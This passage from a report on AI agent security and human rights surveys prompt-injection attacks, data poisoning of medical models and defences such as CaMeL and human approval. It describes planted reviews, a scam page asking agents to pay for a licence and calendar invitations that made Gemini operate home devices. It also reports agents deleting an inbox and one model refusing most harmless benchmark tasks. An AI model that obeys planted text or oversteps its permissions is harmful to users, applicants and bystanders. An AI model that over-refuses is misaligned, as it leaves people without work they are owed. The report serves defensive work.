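Checking an agent's action before it happens can prevent harm, while checking afterwards helps only if the action can be reversed. Anthropic's study of paid testers found that people approve dangerous requests surprisingly often.

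The same three features matter when there is no attacker. In a study called "Agents of Chaos", 20 researchers observed six agents built with OpenClaw and recorded about a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an email inbox, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). An employer that finds an empty inbox should therefore not assume that an attacker emptied it.

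### Twelve ways to harm someone through a shopping agent

Most benchmarks report whether an attack worked, without saying who was worse off. Wang and colleagues organise theirs, StakeBench, around the victim. Released in June 2026, it tests agents in a working copy of an online shop, with invented customers and no real money. The attacker can write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could write, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The benchmark covers 12 harms:

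| Harm to the user | Harm to a seller | Harm to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts order or payment details in public | The agent gives a biased assessment of a product | The agent acts on fake messages from the shop |
| The agent posts personal details in public | The agent posts an unfair rating or review | The agent acts without proper authorisation |
| The agent buys the product the attacker prefers | The agent cancels or abandons a purchase | The agent skips normal steps or confirmations |
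| The agent changes the delivery address or the quantity | The agent places duplicate orders | The agent goes round in circles without finishing |

The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gives 264 cases. They ran every case three times on four agents, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs. Each agent paired one of two browser programs, NanoBrowser or BrowserUse, with one of two models, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

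Nine of the templates were direct injections, included for comparison, so only 1,872 of the runs tested indirect injection. In those runs, the attacks succeeded 41.67% to 68.59% of the time, depending on the agent. No agent reliably resisted any of the harms. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, which is another reason to test the whole agent and not just its model.

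Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the attack disrupted the user's task. Together, the two measures give four possible outcomes. The examples here involve a user who asks an agent to buy a lamp.

| | The user's task is completed | The user's task is disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **The attack succeeds** | "Stealthy parasitism": the agent buys the lamp and also posts the user's address in a review | "Compounded failure": the agent abandons the lamp because of a fake safety recall, as the attacker wanted |
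| **The attack fails** | "Robust behavior": the agent ignores the planted text and buys the lamp | "Misaligned disruption": the agent does not post the address, but never gets to the checkout |

Attacks on users succeeded in about 50% of runs but disrupted the task in only about 19%. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the agent harmed the user and still completed the task in at least about 31% of runs. A user who checked only that the task was complete would have missed the harm in those runs.

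Attacks on sellers succeeded more often, in 57% to 60% of runs, and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. The figures for harm to the platform are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues labelled every indirect attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform in some way. Their finding that platform harm is nearly universal therefore follows from their definitions.

### What made the attacks easier

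Attacks worked best when the harmful act resembled what the user had asked for. The agents bought the attacker's product in 71% to 79% of runs when it was in the same category as the product the user wanted, and in about 30% when it was in a different category. For the recruitment agent, this suggests that an attacker's request to invite the wrong applicant is more dangerous than one to buy gift cards, and the assessor should test it more heavily.

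The results also depended on how reliably the agent reached the planted text. In one group of tests with BrowserUse, attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started at the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it started at the planted review. Some agents apparently avoided being hijacked only because they failed to reach the review. A more competent agent would reach it more often, so it could be hijacked more often even if it were no more likely to follow the planted instructions after reading them.

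False claims in a product image worked as well as a false review. In a small experiment with three packs of the same drink, the researchers added false promotional claims to the image of the least popular pack. The rate at which agents chose that pack rose from 10% to 77%, but only to 23% when the page also showed poor customer ratings.

These figures are limited because the benchmark covers one shop, the two models are no longer the newest, and the researchers tested no defences. Some of the users' requests also gave the agent considerable freedom, for example to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, including those of agents that ran on GPT-5, but in about 91% of the cases that human reviewers checked, they agreed with it on whether the attack had succeeded.

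### People who never chose the agent

Sellers, unlike the user, had no say in whether an agent did the shopping. In one of StakeBench's attacks, the user asks the agent to write a review based on what other customers say. A planted review claims that a batch of the product is contaminated and that the favourable reviews are fake, so the agent posts a low rating that repeats the claim. The seller then has a damaging public review that appears to come from a genuine customer, and later shoppers and their agents may rely on it.

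Counting one victim per attack can also hide other victims. StakeBench classes an induced purchase as a harm to the user, who gets a product they did not want. But the seller of the product the user wanted has lost a sale, and if the two products are equally good, that seller may be the only one worse off. The displaced applicant in the recruitment example is in the same position, since the employer may be satisfied with the person it hired.

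An assessor should list everyone affected by each action the agent can take. For an agent that posts reviews, this includes the seller and later customers, and for one that sends rejections, it includes people who have never heard of the agent and cannot switch it off.

### Property and livelihood

Article 17 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to property, but the two UN covenants do not. Losing savings or work can also threaten the adequate standard of living that article 11 of the ICESCR protects.

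In 2026, security companies found several live websites containing text intended to make agents pay money or destroy data. None of the attempts described below has a confirmed victim.

In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*. It described a website that instructed any agent reading it to delete its database. It also described an advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden messages telling AI reviewers to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a real advertisement checker.

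In April, Google reported finding websites with commands to delete every file on the user's computer. It considered the commands unlikely to work and thought most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Forcepoint found more serious attempts, including a text with the full details of a PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

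By July, someone was running a more organised scheme. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website disguised as documentation for programming software. Its makers had optimised it to rank high in search results, so an agent looking for coding help might well find it. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error message and gave the agent payment instructions. The makers also used the site to try to cheat human programmers in the same way. Zscaler found 10 related code repositories, each leading to a similar website.

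Zscaler tested the scam on its own agent, which could make payments in a closed environment with no real money and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models it tried paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows only what could happen, although Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts this page asked for, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier scams.

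A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and told agents to treat it as the official one. None of the 26 models was fooled when the genuine site was available for comparison. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the fake when it was shown alongside other web sources, and another accepted it when it was shown alone. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reasonably concludes that susceptibility depends heavily on the model and the context it is given.

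Three dollars is a trivial loss, but the scammer chose the amount on the page. An agent with no spending limit might have paid more.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The information Binance has published does not support calling the theft the first great prompt injection disaster, though people may do so because an AI tool played a part in it.

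*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers invited a Binance engineer to interviews for an invented job and gave him an "assignment" to download. The download contained malicious software that gave them access to his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to take over two colleagues' computers. One of the colleagues had a credential for installing software on Binance's systems, which the attackers used nine days later to start the theft.

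Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling" but has not explained what the tool did or how the attackers controlled it. Its account does not mention prompt injection or data poisoning. The attackers may have used the engineer's access to run the tool just as he could have. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed a model.

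The case still matters to an assessor because of the tool's permissions. Whatever the method, a tool available to one engineer helped the attackers reach two other people's computers. In April, Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks had warned that attackers who get inside a company will go straight to its internal AI agent, Khaleej Times reported. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

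Binance froze assets worth about $2.85 billion and said it was repaying all customers whose funds were stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). If it does, the customers' loss will be largely reversible because the company could afford to cover it, whereas someone whose own agent pays a scammer may have nobody to repay them.

### Security at home

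*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) showed that an attacker could operate devices in a person's home by sending a calendar invitation. The target was Google's assistant Gemini, which was connected to the user's calendar and household devices. The attacker put instructions in the invitation's text, and Gemini read them when the user later asked about the week's events. Gemini was instructed to wait for the user's next ordinary reply, such as a word of thanks, and then act. In the researchers' demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, Gemini turned off lights, opened shutters and switched on a boiler.

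The delay made the attack harder to notice and prevent. The harmful act came after a message from the user, so it could pass for something the user had requested.

This was an experiment on a real product, in a home whose occupants had agreed to it. The researchers told Google about the flaws in February 2025, and Google introduced new protections before the findings were published. Google said it knew of no malicious use.

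The calendar leak described earlier used the same entry point to obtain information, but in this attack the agent acted on the physical world. That involves article 17 of the ICCPR, which protects the home as well as privacy, and may also involve the right to security of person. Someone who can open the shutters can look inside, and a violent former partner could use the same access to frighten the person who lives there. The attack also affects everyone else in the home, including children and visitors, although only one person connected the assistant.

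### Health

The medical studies are all experiments, and no real patient took part in the attacks. They tested models that give advice or interpret images, so a patient or doctor would still have to act on the answer before it could do harm. An agent that renews prescriptions or books appointments could remove that step.

Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a public collection of training text (*Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost about $5 to generate. Clinicians who did not know which model they were reviewing found 4.8% more harmful content in the poisoned model's output than in the clean model's.

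The increase is small, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. But this attack used no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital choosing a model by its test scores would have had no warning. A filter that compared the models' answers with a database of established medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although about one in five of its alarms was false.

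**Injected advice.** In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The 12 scenarios included requests about opioids and about drugs in pregnancy. In half of the 216 conversations, software added the attacker's text to the patient's messages, as a malicious browser extension could. The patient would see an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

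The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), and the effect persisted in 75 of the 108 follow-ups. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide to a pregnant patient, the attack succeeded 33 of 36 times. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, which a later correction could not undo.

The researchers then tried one pregnancy scenario on three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the unsafe advice in all five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five conversations are too few to estimate a precise rate, since a model that failed 55% of the time would fail all five in about one test in 20. Even so, the results show that cheap models are not the only vulnerable ones.

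*Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models that interpret medical images. In some attacks, the text planted in the image was too faint for a person to notice. All four models could be made to give harmful answers, for example by overlooking a visible tumour. An attacker would need to alter the image before the model processed it, which is harder than sending an email. But a hospital that receives scans from many outside clinics does not directly control all of them.

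### Ranking the recruitment agent's actions

An employer can't test every action equally, so it has to set priorities. Security companies' severity scales can give odd results when applied to human rights. Unit 42 grades attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. It rates an unauthorised payment as high severity and manipulation of a hiring decision as medium, so a $3 payment to a scammer ranks above an attack that stops someone from getting a job.

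The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), the main international standard for companies, judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. An assessor can apply this to an agent in four steps:

1. List every action the agent can take, including leaving something out.
2. For each action, describe the worst thing an attacker could realistically make the agent do, and what it would mean for the person hit hardest.
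3. Estimate how many people one successful attack could affect, and whether they could get back what they lost.
4. Sort the actions by gravity, then by reversibility, then by the number of people.

The table does this for the recruitment agent, before any of the restrictions suggested earlier are applied. It assumes that 40 people apply for each job and that the agent can reach the files of all 600 current applicants and 8,000 past ones. The first row uses the earlier total for a leak, which also includes the current applicants' referees. The memory row uses the earlier example, in which a false note affected 20 rankings. The rows on notes, deletions, rejections and rankings count everyone whose application the attack could affect, because all of them are entitled to fair consideration, even those who would not have got an interview.

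| Rank | Action | Realistic worst case | Effect on the person hit hardest | People affected | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email anyone, with attachments | The agent sends the files of current and past applicants to a stranger | Physical danger, for someone in hiding | Up to 9,797 | No |
| 2 | Save a note to memory | A false requirement distorts later rankings | Loss of a job | About 800 | Partly, until each post is filled |
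| 3 | Delete applications | The agent removes the attacker's rivals and everyone else | Loss of a job | 599 | Partly, if there is a backup and the post is still open |
| 4 | Send rejections | The agent rejects every rival | Loss of a job | 39 | Partly, until the post is filled |
| 5 | Summarise the inbox | The agent omits a request for an accessible interview room | Loss of a job | 1 | Partly, until the interview |
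| 6 | Save a ranking | The agent moves the attacker to the top | Loss of a job, if nobody corrects it | 39 | Yes, if a recruiter checks it before the agent acts on it |
| 7 | Send a standard invitation | The agent invites someone by mistake | A wasted journey | A few | Mostly, if the employer pays the costs |

Saving a note comes second because one note can affect many later decisions, even though it looks harmless in a list of permissions. The saved ranking is near the bottom only because a recruiter checks it. If the agent sends invitations and rejections automatically, nobody can correct the ranking in time, and it belongs next to the rejections in fourth place.

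An employer might reasonably dispute the decision to rank the number of people affected last. This order keeps a danger to one person's life from ranking below a minor nuisance to thousands. But it could undervalue a moderate harm on a huge scale, such as an agent unfairly screening out a million applicants across a whole industry. The assessor should separately review any action that affects a very large number of people.

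The ranking leaves out how likely each attack is, which the assessor has to measure. Likelihood is useful for choosing between actions of similar severity, but a low likelihood is a poor reason to move the first row down the list, because the employer could not undo even one successful attack.

The order also applies only to this agent and this use. A clinic that adapted the same software to manage appointments would need a new table. Cancelling one appointment there could delay treatment for a patient with a heart condition. The clinic could rebook in a minute, but that would help only if somebody noticed the cancellation before the patient became seriously ill.

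## Choosing defences and knowing what each leaves open

Once an employer has ranked its agent's actions by the harm they could cause, it has to decide how to guard each one. It should start with defences that limit what a hijacked agent can do, because these still help when an attack gets through. It should then add defences that make hijacking less likely.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, similarly distinguishes deterministic from probabilistic controls. Deterministic controls are rules that ordinary code enforces the same way every time, such as a limit on which files the agent can open. Probabilistic controls, such as detectors, catch some attacks and miss others. The brief describes both as useful but advises against relying on detection alone.

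### Withholding the task or the permission

An employer can prevent misuse of an agent by not installing one. May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping steps that add little value. For the warehouse job, applicants could enter their certificates and years of experience in a form, and ordinary code could sort the answers. An applicant could still lie on the form but could not give the sorting code a command.

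If the employer does use an agent, the agencies recommend giving it only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. The software should check permissions at every tool call, not just when the agent starts. In the guidance's invented example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and nobody reviews its permissions after installation. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

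Meta's "Rule of Two", which Poireault describes, builds on Willison's three conditions for a leak: private data, untrusted text and an outward channel. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in a session unless a person has to approve its actions. The employer would therefore have to remove the recruitment agent's outward channel or have a recruiter approve what the agent sends. Ariel Fogel of OWASP warns that some attacks work with only two of the conditions.

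Software can also set permissions separately for each request. In Progent, a language model works out from the user's request which tool calls the task needs, and ordinary code blocks the rest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defences on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and booking travel. Averaged over five models, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 27.8% to 2.9%. When there was no attack, the agents completed 67% of their tasks with Progent and 73% without it.

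Progent reduced task completion much more on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 47% to 7% with one model and from 37% to 2% with another. Granting the right permissions in advance is hard when nobody can predict what a task will involve, so an employer should measure the drop on its own tasks.

Narrower requests also help and take almost no extra effort. Without any defence, the standard attack against GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user's request specified everything, and in 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Only four tasks were this open-ended, but a second model showed the same pattern. A recruiter should therefore ask the agent to score CVs against five named criteria rather than to "deal with the applications".

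Limits on permissions fail if the attacker can work within them or change them. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included everything the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries that were supposed to contain it. The agencies therefore advise against letting an agent modify its own privileges.

### Separating trusted and untrusted text

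A developer can also build an agent so that planted text never reaches the part that chooses its actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the design builds on his earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models.

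Suppose a recruiter asks the agent to email an interview invitation to the applicant whose CV is in a certain file. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the recruiter's request and the tool descriptions, but not the CV. It writes a short program that opens the CV, finds the email address and sends the invitation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and opens the CV.
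3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the CV and returns the email address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the address carries the same labels.
5. Before sending the invitation, the interpreter checks the labels against the employer's rules. For example, it might send the email only to an address it already trusts, and otherwise ask the recruiter.

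A hidden command in the CV to send out every applicant's file would fail, because the program has no such step and the model reading the CV has no tools. The hidden text could still make that model return the attacker's email address instead of the applicant's. Willison's earlier design had this weakness, which CaMeL's labels and rules are meant to address.

CaMeL stops almost every attack in AgentDojo, but estimates vary of how many ordinary tasks it can still complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its task performance "comparable" to that of an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion much further, from 73% to 37% on average, though no attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time against any of their five models.

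The choice of model probably explains much of this disagreement. The planner has to write a working program without seeing the data, which is difficult for the small, cheap models that Ma and colleagues mostly used. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks and found that it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. These tests were run without configuring any of CaMeL's rules about data, and those rules could block further tasks.

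CaMeL cannot carry out a task whose steps come from untrusted text. For example, if a recruiter asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the planner would have to read the email to write the program, which CaMeL does not allow.

Fixing the plan in advance is also a poor fit for agents that operate a computer through the screen, since they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the planner write alternative branches into the program beforehand. Their programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. Large commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could not add new steps to the program but could still trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for example with a fake cookie notice.

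Protecting each agent separately is not enough when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The first agent copied text from the applicant database, including a planted command, into its instructions to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so it followed the command and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

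The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels on the data. Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. Agent memory could have the same weakness if the software saves a note without its labels and a later session treats the note as trusted.

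Someone has to write and update CaMeL's rules, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent rules. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request. If a recruiter pastes an applicant's words into that request, the planner will read any commands in them.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules apply to one tool call at a time, while the program is running, and cannot easily express a requirement such as "every application must eventually get a decision from a recruiter". CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it starts, so it can reject a plan that breaks such a requirement.

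An employer with a predictable task may not need a planning model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses several designs that prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The recruitment agent follows the same steps for every job, so a programmer could write them once. That would avoid the failures that occur when a planning model writes a faulty program.

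Applicants would still face the serious risk that hidden text in a CV could raise its score, even if the text could not trigger an email, because a model has to read each CV to score it.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, putting the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. They give the model examples with conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. This protection comes with the model, so the deployer doesn't have to build it.

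Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. According to *AgentDyn*, it completed about 80% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, but only 53.4% of the more open-ended *AgentDyn* tasks. It still did better there than every other defence in the comparison.

Newer general-purpose models are much harder to hijack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and not once in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. These models differ in many ways, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from ranking instructions. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

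Training a model to be cautious may make it refuse legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. If a recruitment agent refused harmless tasks like this, it would leave some honest applicants' files unread.

Ranking instructions also does little against a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a claim that the employer has waived a requirement. If Ye and colleagues are right that models infer a text's source mainly from its style, an attacker can also imitate the style of a higher-ranked source.

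### Detecting planted text

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors, which look for planted instructions before the model reads the text. PromptGuard, ProtectAI and PIGuard score each sentence that a tool returns, and the software deletes the suspicious ones. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool's result, then returns the result without the planted instructions. The table gives averages for the same five models on AgentDojo.

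| Detector | Tasks completed when there is no attack | Success rate of the standard attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27.8% |
| PromptGuard | 74% | 24.2% |
| DataFilter | 71% | 6.0% |
| ProtectAI | 46% | 4.5% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0.0% |

PIGuard has a perfect score against this attack, but it also deletes text that the agent needs. A supplier that advertised only the last column would hide this serious drawback. DataFilter has the best balance in this test.

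Ma and colleagues also found that many published defences that do well against fixed attacks fail against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to get around the defence. A deployer should therefore ask whether anyone has tested a detector against adaptive attacks. The agencies say only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks.

Willison argues that a 99% detection rate is a "failing grade" in security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. That seems right for an attack that could expose thousands of people's files. A detector that stops most attempts is still worth having against an attack that moves one applicant up a ranking. This holds only if a person reviews the CVs it flags, because detectors also flag honest applicants.

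Adding a second detector may give less protection than expected, because it can miss the same attacks as the first. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if both look for commands, both will miss attacks that use false statements instead.

### Asking a person to approve

Requiring human approval can stop a harmful action whatever caused it, including a backdoor or an ordinary mistake by the agent. However, most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

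People approve too readily partly because almost every request is harmless, so saying yes becomes a habit. Willison notes that this can happen to experts too, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email while tired from jet lag.

The approval screen may also leave out information the person needs to judge the request. A request to invite five named applicants looks normal even if hidden text put one of them on the list. To find the mistake, the recruiter would have to read the other applicants' CVs, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals that people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

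Asking people for approval less often should help. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year, and its agent opens a file, saves a score and sends an email for each. Approving every action would mean 30,000 requests, or 120 on each of 250 working days. If 40 people apply for each job, approving one shortlist per job would mean 250 requests, or one per working day. A recruiter has time to examine one shortlist a day properly, especially if the screen also shows the applicants who narrowly missed it.

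The agencies say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, planted text could cause it to skip approval. The agencies recommend approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and for any request to delete logs. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels: most reading is allowed automatically, changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation, and emails, payments and anything irreversible need strict approval.

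There is little evidence on how well such schemes work with real people. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a permission system that refers some blocked actions to a person, and found that it reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points. But the researchers simulated the approvals, and a simulated approver does not get tired or bored, so the study does not show whether a recruiter would notice an attack.

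### Defending against poisoned training data

CaMeL's protection assumes that the planning model has not been compromised. If an attacker has put a backdoor in it, the model could write a malicious program without reading any planted text. Restricted permissions still help, since a poisoned agent with no email tool cannot send an email. *Bounded Agents* designs its checks for this situation, assuming that the model may make whatever tool call an attacker chooses.

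**Records of where data came from.** The employer records who supplied each training example, when they supplied it, and which model version used it. The agencies similarly recommend a register of approved outside components. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the employer can use the training records to remove that contractor's examples and retrain the model, but records do not stop poisoning.

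**Filtering** removes nonsense, duplicates and text from untrustworthy sources before training. An employer can also look for weak CVs with top marks. Strict filters may remove unusual but legitimate examples, such as CVs from people with uncommon careers. Research from 2026 found that some poison survives filtering.

**Comparison with a clean model.** An employer that uses a model to screen CVs can train a second copy without one supplier's examples, then give both models the same test CVs. If only the original favours a certain certificate, that supplier's examples are the likely cause. The employer should repeat the comparison because results vary between training runs. Checking five suppliers takes at least five extra copies and may still miss a backdoor. The method rarely works for pretraining data, because an employer has no clean copy of a commercial model.

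**Further training on clean data** almost eliminated some backdoors in the experiments described earlier, but another still worked in 92.7% of test cases. Even when the training works, an employer that does not know the trigger cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone, so the training is only a precaution.

For many employers, the cheapest protection against data poisoning is not to fine-tune a model. They can instead put the selection criteria in the agent's standing instructions, where anyone can read and check them. The only remaining poisoning risk is then in the model they buy.

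### Can prompt injection be solved?

Some security specialists, including Fogel and David C, think prompt injection is inherent in current language models and that deployers can only contain it. Fogel wants organisations to focus on what an injected agent can do and on monitoring fast enough to stop it.

Others expect guarantees from the design of the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum says CaMeL provides deterministic security guarantees because ordinary code enforces its rules. Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI. But the CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, says that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved."

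These two views are more compatible than they seem. CaMeL is a form of containment. It restricts what can happen after planted text misleads the model, but does not make the model better at telling instructions from data. Its guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, not whether the information behind them is correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that even an agent that follows no outside instructions can do harm if an attacker controls the data it passes to a tool.

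In hiring, much of the harm comes from that kind of data. A well-designed system could guarantee that one applicant's CV never causes the agent to email out another applicant's, but no design discussed here guarantees that the agent scores applicants fairly.

A third hope is that training will keep reducing attacks' success rate until it hardly matters. The results for newer models support this, and employers already accept that human recruiters are sometimes fooled. But a text that hijacks a model could work against every employer that uses that model, whereas a lie that fools one recruiter may not fool the next.

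A different kind of model might be able to separate instructions from data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* treats this as an open question, because the separation might make models worse at following legitimate instructions.

For now, deployers should assume that some attacks will succeed. The agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Better training is a good reason to choose a newer model, but it does not yet justify giving that model unrestricted access.

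### Defences for the recruitment agent

The table applies these choices to the recruitment agent.

| Defence | What the employer could do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold tasks and permissions | Let the agent score CVs, but not delete files, write its own emails or save notes | Hidden text can raise an applicant's score |
| Separate trusted and untrusted text | Have ordinary code run fixed steps and score each CV in its own session | The model that scores a CV still has to read it |
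| Rank instructions | Choose the model that does best in the employer's own tests | Reworded commands and false statements |
| Detect planted text | Score only the text visible on the page, and have a person review CVs with hidden text | False statements in plain view |
| Require approval | Have a recruiter check each shortlist, and the applicants just below it, before any email goes out | The recruiter may trust the scores too much |
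| Guard against poisoning | Avoid fine-tuning, or use only examples with a recorded source | A backdoor in the model the employer buys |

Scoring only visible text prevents most of the hidden text found in real CVs from affecting the score, without accusing anyone. The employer should make an exception for documents prepared for screen readers.

The employer should then repeat its tests, including the comparison between groups of applicants, with all the defences switched on. If planted text still moves too many applicants up or down the shortlist, the employer can give the agent a less important task, such as checking that each application is complete, and leave the scoring to recruiters.

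## Assigning legal responsibility and providing a remedy

Even a well-defended agent will sometimes follow planted text, and somebody will lose a job interview or have their address exposed. The attacker may be anonymous or in another country, so the person harmed usually has to seek a remedy from the employer, the agent's supplier or the state.

### Whether a private attack violates human rights

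An applicant who hides a command in a CV does not breach the ICCPR, because the treaty binds only states. Lawyers often reserve the word "violation" for states and call the harm done by private parties "abuse". Global NAPs, a website about national plans on business and human rights, for example, describes the state's duty as protection against abuses by third parties.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that the two covenants require states both to refrain from violating people's rights and to protect those rights from interference by others. A state could breach the duty to protect if it let employers run unprotected agents on people's files and gave those people nowhere to complain, even if a private person wrote the attack. If a ministry runs the agent, the state is also the deployer and has a direct duty to respect applicants' rights.

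There is a reasonable case for treating these attacks only as security failures. The deployer is a victim too, and security teams already know how to report a flaw, fix it and test the fix. Just Security points out that companies' human rights commitments are voluntary and not internationally enforceable, so calling the attack a rights violation may achieve little against a company. A company that expects to be accused of violating human rights may also be less willing to admit that an attack happened.

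Describing the attack as a security failure is accurate, but it gives the employer and the state little guidance on what they should do for the people harmed. A security team can close the incident once the agent works properly again, even though the applicant still has no interview. Human rights law requires someone to find out who was harmed, whether they belong to the same group and what would remedy the harm.

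**The attacker's criminal liability.** The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires its members to criminalise unauthorised access to computers, interference with data and computer-related fraud. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to data, which seems to describe an attacker who makes an agent email out 40 CVs. An applicant who hides invented experience in an application may commit fraud, because the UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to machines as well as people. A hidden command to rank the applicant first is harder to prosecute as fraud, because a command is neither true nor false. Convicting an attacker of any of these offences does not give the displaced applicant an interview.

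### What states and companies owe

On 18 June 2026 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, published a report on states' duty of due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Due diligence is the care a state must take to prevent harm, including harm by others. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that OHCHR traces this duty to older cases such as Corfu Channel, rather than presenting it as new for AI. In that case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn ships about mines that it must have known were in its waters.

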